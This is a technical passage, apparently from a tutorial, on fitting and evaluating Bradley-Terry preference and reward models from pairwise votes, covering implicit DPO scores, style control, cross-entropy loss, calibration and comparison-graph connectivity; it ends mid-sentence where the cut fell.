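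Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises one response's log-probability from −100 under the reference model to −90. Its implicit score is then 1.0. Another response's log-probability falls from −40 to −42, so its score is −0.2. The model predicts that the first response wins 77% of votes, although it remains far less probable than the second. The score measures how much training changed a response's probability, so a long response can score well even though long responses are improbable under any language model.

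Scoring with an implicit reward therefore needs both networks, as *RMGAP* (2026) notes when describing its own use of the method. *Reward Auditor* drops the reference term when the reference model is unavailable. The score then depends on the raw probability of the response, which falls with every added token, so the score tends to favour short answers.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit scores with ordinary reward models. They trained both kinds from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), using the same comparisons and loss, so only the formula for the score differed. One training set was UltraFeedback, which contains chat responses with preference labels from GPT-4, and the other contained correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind ranked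 correctly, where 50% is chance.

| Training data | Test data | Reward model | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75% | 65% |
| Chat | The same responses paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same set | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

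The implicit score did worse when the wording changed but the meaning stayed close to the training data. Razin and colleagues explain this by calculating how one training step on one comparison changes the score of another response. In a reward model, the change depends on how similar the responses' hidden vectors are. Language models tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so raising the score of a winning response also tends to raise the score of a paraphrase. An implicit score depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one token can lower that of another that could fill the same place, such as "certainly" and "sure" at the start of a reply.

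They demonstrated the effect with prompts that ask whether the language model agrees with a statement. In training, four phrasings of agreement always beat four phrasings of disagreement, and both kinds of score learned this perfectly. On paraphrases of these replies, the reward models were right every time, while the implicit scores were right about 2% of the time. That is much worse than guessing, and it fits the explanation that a winning phrase takes probability away from its synonyms.

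An earlier explanation was that an implicit score is harder to learn because the same network must be able to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle where a route through a graph is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit score identified 99% of the correct routes in new pairs, slightly more than the reward model did, even though the underlying language model could not produce a single correct route.

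These results favour an ordinary reward model for predicting votes on prompts and responses like those in the training data. But after training on chat, the implicit score was ten percentage points more accurate on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. None of these tests used fresh human votes. Someone who has already trained a language model with DPO can use the implicit score without further training, so it is worth testing on held-out votes before fitting anything else.

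### How a system's score relates to its responses' scores

Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicts how good a system's answer will be before the system writes it, and a reward model scores the answer itself. In principle the response scores determine the system scores. If Y and Y′ are random responses from systems i and j to prompt x, then

P(i beats j given x) = average of logistic( r(x, Y) − r(x, Y′) ) over the responses the two systems might write.

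A model of systems estimates the left-hand side directly from votes, without having to learn what makes a response good.

The other way to get a score for a system is to average its response scores. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested whether the prompt alone is enough to predict this average. They drew 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five systems in the Llama and Gemma families. They scored every response with a reward model and trained a linear model to predict each system's average score from an embedding of the prompt. For one of the three reward models they tried, the linear model explained 46% to 59% of the variance in the averages on new prompts, but only 19% to 34% within mathematics.

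This approach is not guaranteed to work, because a reward model fitted to comparisons can add any offset to all the scores for a prompt, and the average score includes that offset. If the offsets were random, no predictor could learn the averages. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that reward models' scores stay on a roughly common scale because the training data contain many prompts with few responses each. But if the offsets are predictable, a predictor could explain much of the variance by recognising prompts on which every system scores well, which would not help in choosing between systems. The better evidence from Hasanaliyev and colleagues is that sending each prompt to the system with the highest predicted score earned more reward than using the best system for each category of prompt.

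Unlike Prompt-to-Leaderboard, the method can add a new system using only some of its responses and a reward model, without collecting votes or refitting the predictors for the other systems. However, it inherits every mistake in the reward model, and the system with the highest average score does not always win the most votes. Suppose that on some prompt, system i's responses score 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, while system j's always score 0. System i has the higher average, 0.25, which would suggest that it wins 56% of votes against j, but it actually wins 45%. The actual win rate matters more to a company that wants to satisfy the most users on each prompt.

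### What to count as context

The context is usually the prompt, but a score can depend on anything that is the same for both responses and is known when someone uses the score.

Conversation history satisfies both conditions. A request to "make it shorter" means little without the text it refers to. A reward model handles history easily, because the earlier turns become part of its input. History is harder to handle in a model that scores systems, because one of the two competitors may have written some of it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard where this always happens. People chat with a system of their choice, and the site occasionally offers them a second response from another system. The current system may have an advantage, because the user chose it and the conversation already follows its style, or a disadvantage, if the user is getting tired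 of it. Scale AI adds two terms to the log-odds, one for which competitor was already in the conversation and a constant for any preference between left and right. Without the first term, the systems' scores would include the current system's advantage or disadvantage.

The context should also include any criterion that annotators are told to use. The same two responses can get opposite votes when one annotator is asked which is more accurate and another which is friendlier. If the criterion is a sentence, it can go into the reward model's input next to the prompt. If there are only a few fixed criteria, the final layer can have one output for each. Lambert quotes instructions under which an AI judge considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then gives a single verdict. Human or AI votes collected under such instructions mix the criteria in unrecorded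 proportions, and no choice of score function can separate them afterwards.

The annotator is the hardest case. A constant for each annotator would cancel, as a prompt offset does, so a useful model must let preferences for particular systems or kinds of response vary from person to person. That takes many votes per person. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking of up to 20 systems for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. The rank correlation between a user's ranking and the global one averaged 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They conclude that global rankings do not reflect most users' preferences well.

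The votes are too few to support that. These users had 59 prompts each on average, so each system appeared in about six of a user's comparisons. Even at best, this leaves a standard error of about 0.8 on a score, more than 140 points on Arena's scale. When Gârbacea and colleagues rated the systems from the same votes with the Elo method, the average correlation was 0.43, a difference that comes from the method and not from users' tastes. Elo moves a rating by at most 32 points per vote, which keeps it near its starting value when data are scarce, whereas a plain Bradley-Terry fit can give an extreme score to a system that happened to win its few comparisons. Users may well differ, but measuring how much of the disagreement is noise would require fitting rankings to random sets of 59 votes from the whole crowd.

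Sharing information across annotators helps, as it does across prompts. A model can represent annotators by a few recorded facts, such as language or profession, and estimate how preferences vary with those facts. Gârbacea and colleagues excluded more than 99% of the dataset's 13,383 users because they had cast too few votes, so this approach is the only option for nearly everyone. It doesn't account for differences that the recorded facts don't explain.

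### Why length and formatting are a different kind of variable

People tend to prefer longer responses. On Scale AI's site, a response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, therefore began to publish rankings with "style control". Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, give the formula

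P(i beats j) = logistic( s(i) − s(j) + γ · z ),

where z lists the differences between the two responses in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists, and γ contains one coefficient for each. They divide each difference by the sum of the two values, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02, and 40 against 20 as 0.33. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI adds loading time, and found that users preferred slower responses, perhaps because a wait suggests more thought.

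Controlling for these variables still produces a global ranking, because s(i) does not depend on the prompt and each system has one score for all prompts. LMArena's ranking software nevertheless calls the variables "contextual features" in the extension that produces its style-controlled leaderboard.

A prompt's length is the same for both responses, so it affects the predicted vote only if each system has its own slope. A single coefficient shared by all systems is enough for response length, because it differs between the two responses.

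A system affects the length of its response but not the prompt. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which makes a similar correction to an automatic evaluation, treats response length as a mediator, meaning a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. Unlike controlling for the prompt, controlling for length removes the part of a system's advantage that comes from writing longer answers. The result estimates which system would win if the answers were equally long.

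Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chat assistant from the same base model, and compared the results with the version trained by the base model's developer, NVIDIA. In a second round, after further training, the NVIDIA version and the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra had almost equal style-controlled ratings, 1,061 and 1,054, but in direct comparisons NVIDIA's won 39 votes and the other 18. These results can both be correct, because style-controlled ratings exclude the effect of style on the votes. The votes are the better guide to which assistant users will prefer, and predicting them with the style-controlled model requires adding the style term back.

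The coefficients also differ between sets of votes. Each value below is the change in log-odds when the difference in a feature rises by one standard deviation, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
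| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

On Arena, length mattered far more than formatting, but in the newer data lists mattered about as much as length. The intervals are wide because each round had at most about a thousand votes, and because long answers usually contain more lists and headers, which makes their effects hard to separate. An analyst with new votes should re-estimate the coefficients instead of copying Arena's.

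Style control can also overcorrect. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational and that length may be correlated with real quality. Explaining the reasoning step by step makes an answer longer and often better. The regression can't separate voters' preference for the explanation from their preference for the extra words, so it may attribute some of a system's real quality to style.

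## Fitting the score function by cross-entropy

The usual way to fit a score function of any form is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed votes most probable. A set of category rankings with a few hundred parameters and a reward model with billions can therefore use the same loss.

### From the votes to the loss

Take n votes, each with a winner. For vote k, let d(k) be the winning response's score minus the losing response's score on that prompt. The model gave this vote the probability logistic(d(k)). If the votes are independent given the scores, the probability of the whole dataset is the product

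logistic( d(1) ) · logistic( d(2) ) · … · logistic( d(n) ).

The logarithm of this product has its maximum at the same parameters and is a sum, which is much easier to compute. Changing the sign and dividing by n gives the loss to minimise:

L = − (1/n) Σ ln logistic( d(k) ).

This is the cross-entropy, or log loss, of the votes. Each term also equals ln(1 + e^(−d)), and Lambert notes that both forms appear in the literature. In code, a library's log-logistic function is the best choice. If the program computes the logistic function first, the probability rounds to zero when the difference is very negative, and the logarithm of zero is infinite.

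Lambert points out that maximising the average probability of the votes, without the logarithm, is a different objective. Suppose 70% of voters prefer one response and the model predicts that preference with probability q. The average probability it gives to their votes is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, so the model would learn to predict every majority preference with probability 1, whereas the log loss is lowest at q = 0.7.

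Minimising this loss amounts to logistic regression on score differences. In ordinary logistic regression, the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome are a weighted sum of features. With a linear score r(x, y) = u · h(x, y), the log-odds of a vote are

u · ( h(x, y1) − h(x, y2) ),

a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features. Standard software can fit this from one row of differences per vote. The regression should have no intercept unless the analyst wants to measure a preference for the response listed first.

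For a linear score the loss is convex, so any minimum is the lowest one. Training a reward model also adjusts the network that computes h, which removes this guarantee, so two training runs on the same votes can end with different scores.

### What one vote does to the scores

The derivative of one vote's loss with respect to d is

logistic(d) − 1.

For each vote, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to either item's score has a magnitude equal to the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not occur. Training moves against the gradient, so each vote pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down equally, and pushes harder when the model gave that vote a lower probability.

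| Winner's score minus loser's | Probability given to the vote | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | −0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | −0.378 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.974 | −0.622 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | −0.953 |

A vote that the model confidently got wrong changes the scores about twenty times as much as one it confidently got right, which barely changes them.

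If the winner in the second row scores 0.5 and the loser 0, the model gives the vote a probability of 0.622. The loss is −ln 0.622 = 0.474, and the gradient is 0.622 − 1 = −0.378. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the winner's score by 0.038 and lowers the loser's by the same amount. The difference is then 0.576, the probability 0.640 and the loss 0.446.

A neural network's scores are not free numbers, so training changes its weights instead. For the final layer u of a reward model, one vote adds

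learning rate × (1 − logistic(d)) × ( h(x, winner) − h(x, loser) ).

Training thus shifts the layer's weights towards features that winning responses have more of than losing ones. If the network represents both responses by nearly the same vector, the vote changes the weights very little, even if the model gave that outcome a low probability.

Some surprising votes are mistakes. A misclick on an easy comparison produces the kind of vote that has the strongest effect on the fit. The gradient never exceeds 1 in size, which limits the damage from a single misclick, but many misclicks make the fitted score differences on easy pairs smaller.

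The loss also flattens at large differences. Pukdee and colleagues give its second derivative as logistic(d) · (1 − logistic(d)), which is 0.25 at d = 0 but only 0.007 at d = 5. Raising a difference from 5 to 6 lowers the loss on a correctly predicted vote by just 0.004. Votes therefore determine small differences much more precisely than large ones, and a reported difference of 6 means little more than "very likely to win".

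### Training a reward model

A reward model needs the scores of both responses before it can compute any loss. One training step works as follows.

1. Score the prompt with the winning response and the prompt with the losing response, both in the same batch.
2. Subtract the loser's score from the winner's, and average −ln logistic(d) over the comparisons in the batch.
3. Update the weights once, then go on to the next batch.

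In Lambert's example code the scoring and the loss take three lines. Most of the work goes into preparing the pairs of texts.

Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train for only one epoch (one pass through the data) to avoid overfitting. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study comparing reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, trained all its models this way. Most used batches of 64 comparisons and a learning rate that rose during the first 5% of steps and then gradually fell. It removed comparisons in which the prompt and a response exceeded 2,048 tokens, because cutting the texts short would have added noise.

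With a single pass, the training loss also estimates how well the current network predicts votes on new prompts, provided that prompts don't recur and the loss on each batch is measured before the update. From the second pass onwards, the network has already trained on the votes in each batch, so a falling training loss no longer shows that its predictions on new prompts are improving.

Prompts recur when annotators rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained on human preferences, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. Lambert recounts that shuffling these pairs through the dataset caused the reward model to overfit, because one epoch then trained on each response up to eight times. OpenAI instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged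 their losses, so a prompt with 36 pairs had no more weight than one with six. This also takes less compute, because the network scores each of the nine responses once instead of eight times.

The Plackett-Luce model is another option for rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all nine responses, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. With two responses, it is the same as Bradley-Terry.

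Annotators may also record how much better the winner is. Meta used this information for its language model Llama 2 by subtracting a margin m from the difference d, so the loss became −ln logistic(d − m). For example, if the two responses are rated 5 and 2, the margin could be 3. Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements.

A margin also distorts the probabilities. If 70% of voters prefer one response and every vote carries a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a score difference of 1.43. The logistic function turns that into a predicted win rate of 81%. Someone who needs accurate probabilities should leave the margin out.

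### What the loss aims at when voters disagree

Suppose ten people compare the same two responses and seven prefer the first. If d is the first response's score minus the second's, the average loss is

−0.7 ln logistic(d) − 0.3 ln logistic(−d),

and its derivative is logistic(d) − 0.7. The best difference is therefore the one at which the model predicts 70%, which is ln(7/3) = 0.85. There, seven votes each push the difference up with a force of 0.3, and three votes each push it down with a force of 0.7, so the forces cancel. The loss at this point is 0.611. A larger difference of 3 would predict the majority's choice just as well but raise the loss to 0.949, because the three dissenting votes would become very expensive.

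The fitted difference in scores measures how consistently people prefer one response, not how much better it is. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, nearly everyone may choose the one without it, and the difference will be large. Two very different essays that divide opinion will have similar scores.

Wavering voters and firmly divided ones can produce the same 70 to 30 split. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference as the average of its members' probabilities, which covers both cases. If each person votes once on a pair, we can't tell from the votes which case produced the split.

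*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes an alternative for cases where annotators firmly disagree. It uses several reward functions and takes the share that score a response higher as a prediction of the share of annotators who prefer it. If each annotator's choices follow a fixed score function, some set of k functions predicts the population's split with a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k). The bound comes from the variance of the share who prefer a response among k randomly drawn annotators, which is largest when the population is evenly divided. The root-mean-square error is therefore at most about 22 percentage points with five functions and 10 with 25. A developer still has to find such a set, because the result only proves that one exists.

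### When every pair has only one vote

Most pairs in a dataset such as Arena's have a single vote. The loss on such a pair always falls as the score difference in favour of the winner grows, so no finite difference minimises it. A network flexible enough to fit each pair separately can keep increasing these differences and bring the training loss close to zero.

The predictions then become much worse than guessing. Suppose the true preference is 70 to 30 on every pair, and the network has memorised one vote per pair by scoring the winner 5 higher than the loser. Its training loss is 0.007. A second voter agrees with the first only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the expected loss on new votes for the same pairs is 2.11. The expected loss would be 0.693 if the network predicted 50% for every pair, and 0.611 if it predicted the true probabilities.

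A model avoids this if it cannot distinguish every pair. When the score depends on features that many pairs share, such as whether the response answers the question, votes on similar pairs act like repeated votes on one pair, and the best score difference is again finite as long as some of those votes disagree. Large language models can distinguish individual texts, so their training needs additional limits.

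Regularisation adds a term to the loss that penalises large weights. In a simple example with one vote, the penalty is (λ/2)d², applied directly to the score difference d. As d increases, the loss from the vote falls at a rate of 1 − logistic(d), and the penalty rises at a rate of λd. The total loss is lowest where these rates are equal. This happens at a difference of 1.63 if λ is 0.1, which predicts 84%, and at 0.40 if λ is 1, which predicts 60%. To choose λ, the analyst tries several values and keeps the one with the lowest log loss on held-out votes. *RewardUQ* tuned its penalties on validation data in a similar way, although its criteria also included accuracy and confidence.

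One penalty in *RewardUQ* squares the sum of the two responses' scores, which keeps scores centred on zero and so controls the prompt offset. It doesn't limit the difference between them, because scores of 10 and −10 sum to zero and incur no penalty.

Early stopping ends training when the log loss on held-out votes stops falling. Accuracy is a poor signal for when to stop because it depends only on which response has the higher score, so it can stay level while the score differences grow and the probabilities become too extreme. Stopping after one epoch is a cruder form of early stopping.

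Soft labels use the share of voters who preferred a response in place of a single winner. If the share is t, the loss for the pair is

−t ln logistic(d) − (1 − t) ln logistic(−d),

and the gradient is logistic(d) − t. This is the calculation for seven votes in ten again. Entering the ten votes separately would give the same average gradient, so soft labels contain no extra information beyond the votes. Their advantage is over majority labels, which record a 7 to 3 split as a plain win. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority labels discard information about how difficult a case is, and that models trained on them neglect minority views.

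The share of annotators who prefer one option is only an estimate of the true preference rate, p. *Judging with Confidence* shows that with m independent annotators, this estimate is correct on average and has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. When p is 70%, its standard error is 14 percentage points with ten annotators and 26 with three. Three annotators will also be unanimous 37% of the time, and the score difference that minimizes cross-entropy for a unanimous pair is still infinite.

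One remedy is to add half a vote to each side, which turns a unanimous 3 to 0 into 3.5 to 0.5, or 87.5%. Another is label smoothing, which replaces every 1 with, say, 0.9 and every 0 with 0.1. This caps the optimal score difference at ln 9 ≈ 2.2. But smoothing also biases predictions that were already right. Where the true preference is 70%, it lowers the target to 66%.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

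The true preferences may not fit any set of scores, even with unlimited votes and no overfitting. The theorem of Pukdee and colleagues, cited earlier for how much is lost by using a global ranking, also shows what the fit converges to in this case.

For a prompt x and a pair of responses, let p be the true probability that people prefer the first, q = logistic( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ) the model's prediction, and c the share of all comparisons that are on this prompt and pair. The expected loss is

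Σ c · H(p) + Σ c · KL(p, q), summed over prompts and pairs,

where

- H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)
- KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

To prove this, we group the votes by prompt and pair, regardless of which response won. The expected loss for one pair is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Adding and subtracting H(p) gives the two terms above.

The entropy H(p) is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p, q) measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. Only the divergence depends on the scores, so minimising the loss finds the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the true preferences, where each pair is weighted by how often people compare it.

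If the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the score function is flexible enough to represent them, the closest model is the correct one. The theorem guarantees correct predictions only for pairs that occur in the data. For other pairs, where c is zero, the prediction depends entirely on how the score function generalises.

When no scores match the preference probabilities exactly, the fitted scores depend on how often people compare each pair, as they do for a global ranking. Suppose people compare three responses to one prompt, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. No scores can produce these rates. A 70% win rate requires a score difference of about 0.85, so A would have to score about 1.69 above C, which predicts that A beats C 84% of the time.

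| Pair | True preference | Best fit, equal numbers of comparisons | Best fit, A against C compared ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 64% | 61% |
| B against C | 70% | 64% | 61% |
| A against C | 70% | 76% | 71% |

Making the score depend on the prompt would not remove this dependence, since all three responses answer the same prompt.

The divergence is also larger for errors toward certainty than for equal errors toward 50%. If the true preference is 70%, the divergence is 0.082 for a prediction of 50% and 0.154 for a prediction of 90%. When the model can't match every preference, fitting therefore tends to keep its predictions away from the extremes.

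More data does not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues showed this with simulated votes on 16 items. They created one set of preferences that followed a Bradley-Terry model and another that did not, but gave both the same best-fitting scores. They then trained the same small neural network on samples of increasing size.

| Simulated preferences | Votes | Error in scores | Error in predicted probabilities |
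|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 128 | 0.24 | 6.9 points |
| Bradley-Terry | 131,072 | 0.10 | 2.8 points |
| Not Bradley-Terry | 128 | 0.25 | 10.2 points |
| Not Bradley-Terry | 131,072 | 0.07 | 6.6 points |

With the larger sample, the scores were close to their target in both cases, but the predicted probabilities remained much less accurate when the preferences did not follow the model. Narrow confidence intervals on the scores therefore do not show that the model fits.

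### Checking calibration

A model is calibrated if responses it gives a 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To calculate the usual measure, expected calibration error, the analyst sorts the predictions into bins, such as 60% to 70%, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual win rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If half the predictions average 60% with a win rate of 58%, and the other half average 90% with a win rate of 78%, the error is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.07.

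*RewardUQ* explains that this calculation must include each pair twice, once in each order. Preference datasets often list the winner first. If the calculation used only that order, the first response would always win in every bin, and even a perfect model would look badly calibrated.

A model can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. In the earlier example where A wins 80% of coding votes and 30% of poetry votes, the global ranking predicts 55% for every prompt. A wins 55% of votes overall, so the calibration error is zero, even though the prediction is off by 25 points on both kinds of prompt. Computing the error separately for each kind would reveal the problem. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* adds the log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome. Both are lowest on average only when the model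 predicts the true probability in each case.

*RewardUQ* reports some of the most recent calibration figures for reward models. The researchers trained models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of response pairs. Calibration error was typically below 0.10, meaning that predicted probabilities were off by less than ten percentage points on average. The smaller models gave many predictions near 50% and were slightly overconfident in their other predictions. The researchers suspect that overconfidence in the larger models explains why their results improved little with size.

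These results probably make the models look better calibrated than they are. The researchers chose among training settings with a calibration error below 0.05 on validation data, while many developers select for accuracy alone. RewardBench also designates one response in each pair as correct, so it cannot test whether a model predicts 70% when people split 70 to 30.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested the Bradley-Terry reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark where each prompt has one correct response among four. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two because a small mistake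 can make an otherwise good response wrong.

The calibration calculation may be wrong. The formula in the appendix divides each response's score r by the sum of the four scores. A Bradley-Terry reward model returns the logarithm of a response's strength, so the formula should use e^r in place of r. Unless r already stands for strength in the appendix, the published errors don't measure the calibration of the models' own probabilities.

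Thies and colleagues also tested contextual models on real people's rankings of films and German political parties, using information about each person as the context. The best-calibrated predictions of pairwise preferences came from separate classifiers for each pair of items, with an extra calibration step. When they converted these predictions into a single score per item for each person, calibration became poor. This suggests that requiring scores can itself make predictions less accurate, as the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues would imply if people's preferences do not follow the model. The datasets were small, with 602 people for films and 170 for parties.

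Temperature scaling is often enough to correct an overconfident model. It divides every score difference by a constant T, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out votes. With T = 2, a difference of 3 becomes 1.5 and the prediction falls from 95% to 82%. The order of the responses stays the same, so accuracy does not change. But one constant can't correct a model that is overconfident about code and underconfident about poetry.

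Even when score differences are calibrated, a single score has no meaning on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a reward model's score for one response is not the probability that the response is correct, and that uses such as blocking unsafe answers need a further step to convert scores into probabilities. That step requires examples labelled as correct or incorrect, or as safe or unsafe, which votes do not provide.

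## Collecting comparisons that pin the scores down

In a contextual Bradley-Terry model, a vote gives information only about the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Some properties of the score function therefore stay unknown no matter how many votes people cast, while others are unknown only because people did not compare the right pairs.

### What no number of votes can determine

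Take any score function r and any prompt offset c(x), and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The model's predicted probability depends only on this difference, so r and r′ assign the same probability to every vote and have the same log loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the same proof.

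Adding c(x) to the scores for prompt x never changes the order of responses to that prompt, so picking the best of them is safe. But it can change how those responses rank against responses to other prompts. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 2 and 1, and two responses to another score 0.5 and −0.5. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses keeps both responses to the first prompt. Adding 3 to the scores for the second prompt changes no predicted vote, but the developer would then keep both responses to the second. Using a single quality threshold for all prompts has the same problem.

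Analysts therefore need a normalisation, a rule that selects one score function from those that make the same predictions. When the model scores systems, the rule can require the scores for each prompt to sum to zero, or it can fix one reference system's score at zero for every prompt. If the scores sum to zero, a system that scores higher on one prompt than on another does better on the first relative to the average system, but its answers to the first may still be worse than its answers to the second.

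The normalisation rule also affects the error margins. If the rule fixes one system's score as the reference, that score has no error by definition. When few votes involve the reference system, every other score has a wide error margin, even if the votes compare the other systems precisely with each other. The error margin of the difference between two scores is the same under every normalisation, so it is better to report that.

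### Why reward models' offsets can still be useful

A reward model has no fixed list of responses whose scores could sum to zero. One substitute is to sample extra responses to each prompt and subtract their mean score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* on 378 prompts, each with four responses that annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored the responses, and the researchers kept the 30% with the highest scores. These had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice.

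Subtracting each prompt's mean score left the order within every prompt unchanged but made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. So the original offsets must have contained information about which prompts had good responses. A network computes all its scores with the same weights, so its offsets can't take arbitrary values. The features that distinguish good responses from bad ones within a prompt probably also raise the scores of prompts whose responses are all good.

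A developer who needs scores to be comparable across prompts can collect ratings to supply the missing information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of the same small reward model on rated responses. Only one version's loss included a term that pulled the mean score for each prompt towards the mean rating. On new prompts, that version selected responses rated 0.12 points higher, although it ordered slightly fewer pairs within prompts correctly (75.3% against 76.1%). Accuracy on pairs from the same prompt therefore can't show whether scores are comparable across prompts.

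### A chain of comparisons between all items

Suppose people compare system A with B and system C with D, but never compare systems across the two pairs. If A and C each win 73% of their votes, scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit perfectly, and so do scores of 1, 0, 6 and 5. A would beat C half the time under the first set of scores but 0.7% of the time under the second. More votes on the same two pairs would not help choose between them.

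The comparisons must form a connected graph, in which a chain of comparisons links every pair of items. Otherwise, as Avelar Menendez and colleagues explain, the scores in each disconnected group can shift independently of the rest.

A single vote between A and C would connect the groups but would not pin down the scores. If C won, raising the scores of C and D together would always reduce the loss, so the best-fitting difference between the groups would be infinite. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, cites the classical condition that the graph must be strongly connected. This means that if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each vote, we must be able to follow the arrows from any item to any other.

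Even then, comparisons between the groups are imprecise if few votes link them. If C wins seven of ten votes against A, the estimated difference between their scores is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.7. Every prediction between the groups includes this error, even if people cast thousands of votes within each group.

Separate rankings for each category require a connected comparison graph in every category. Systems that are often compared on coding prompts may have no comparisons linking them, even indirectly, on SQL prompts.

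### Enough variation in the context

A score that depends on prompt features also needs votes on prompts that differ in those features. Suppose the only feature is length, every prompt in the data has 100 tokens, and A wins 60% of votes against B. A's lead in score may be the same at every length, or it may shrink by 1 for every extra 100 tokens. Both versions fit the votes equally well, but for a 300-token prompt the first predicts a win rate of 60% and the second 17%. Two tags that always occur together cause the same problem, because the votes can't show which of them matters.

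A connected graph and varied prompts may not determine the scores if different pairs of systems are compared on different kinds of prompt. Suppose people compare A with B only on coding prompts, and B with C only on poetry prompts. These comparisons link all three systems and cover both kinds of prompt, but if each system has its own slope, they don't determine how A compares with C on either kind.

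Avelar Menendez and colleagues state the requirement for variation as a rank condition on the prompt features of the two systems in each comparison. No dataset can satisfy this condition as written, because adding the same slope to every system never changes a prediction. They also assume that the information matrix, which measures how precisely the votes determine each combination of parameters, is positive definite after normalisation. This second condition is the one to check. Penalised regression returns a unique answer even when it fails, so the software may give no warning. An eigenvalue of the matrix near zero identifies a combination of scores that is determined mostly by the penalty.

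### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues turn these requirements into a bound on how accurately a fitted model orders pairs of responses. One part of the bound is the margin, the size of the true score difference. A model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating that difference is smaller than the margin.

The other part is connectivity, the smallest value of a ratio over all pairs of score functions that the model could represent. The numerator is how much the two functions' score differences disagree on the training pairs, and the denominator is the variance of the gap between the two functions across the test responses. If connectivity is near zero, two functions can agree on nearly everything in the training data and still disagree on the test responses.

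For a fixed set of items with one score each, connectivity depends only on how often people compare each pair. It equals the number of items times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. The table shows connectivity for four responses to one prompt.

| Pairs that people compare, equally often | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| All six pairs | 2.67 |
| A with each of B, C and D | 1.33 |
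| A with B, B with C, C with D | 0.78 |
| A with B, C with D | 0 |

When the responses are closely matched, the chain in the third row needs about 3.4 times as many votes as the first design to estimate its least certain combination of scores equally well.

The bound states that, with high probability and for any threshold k,

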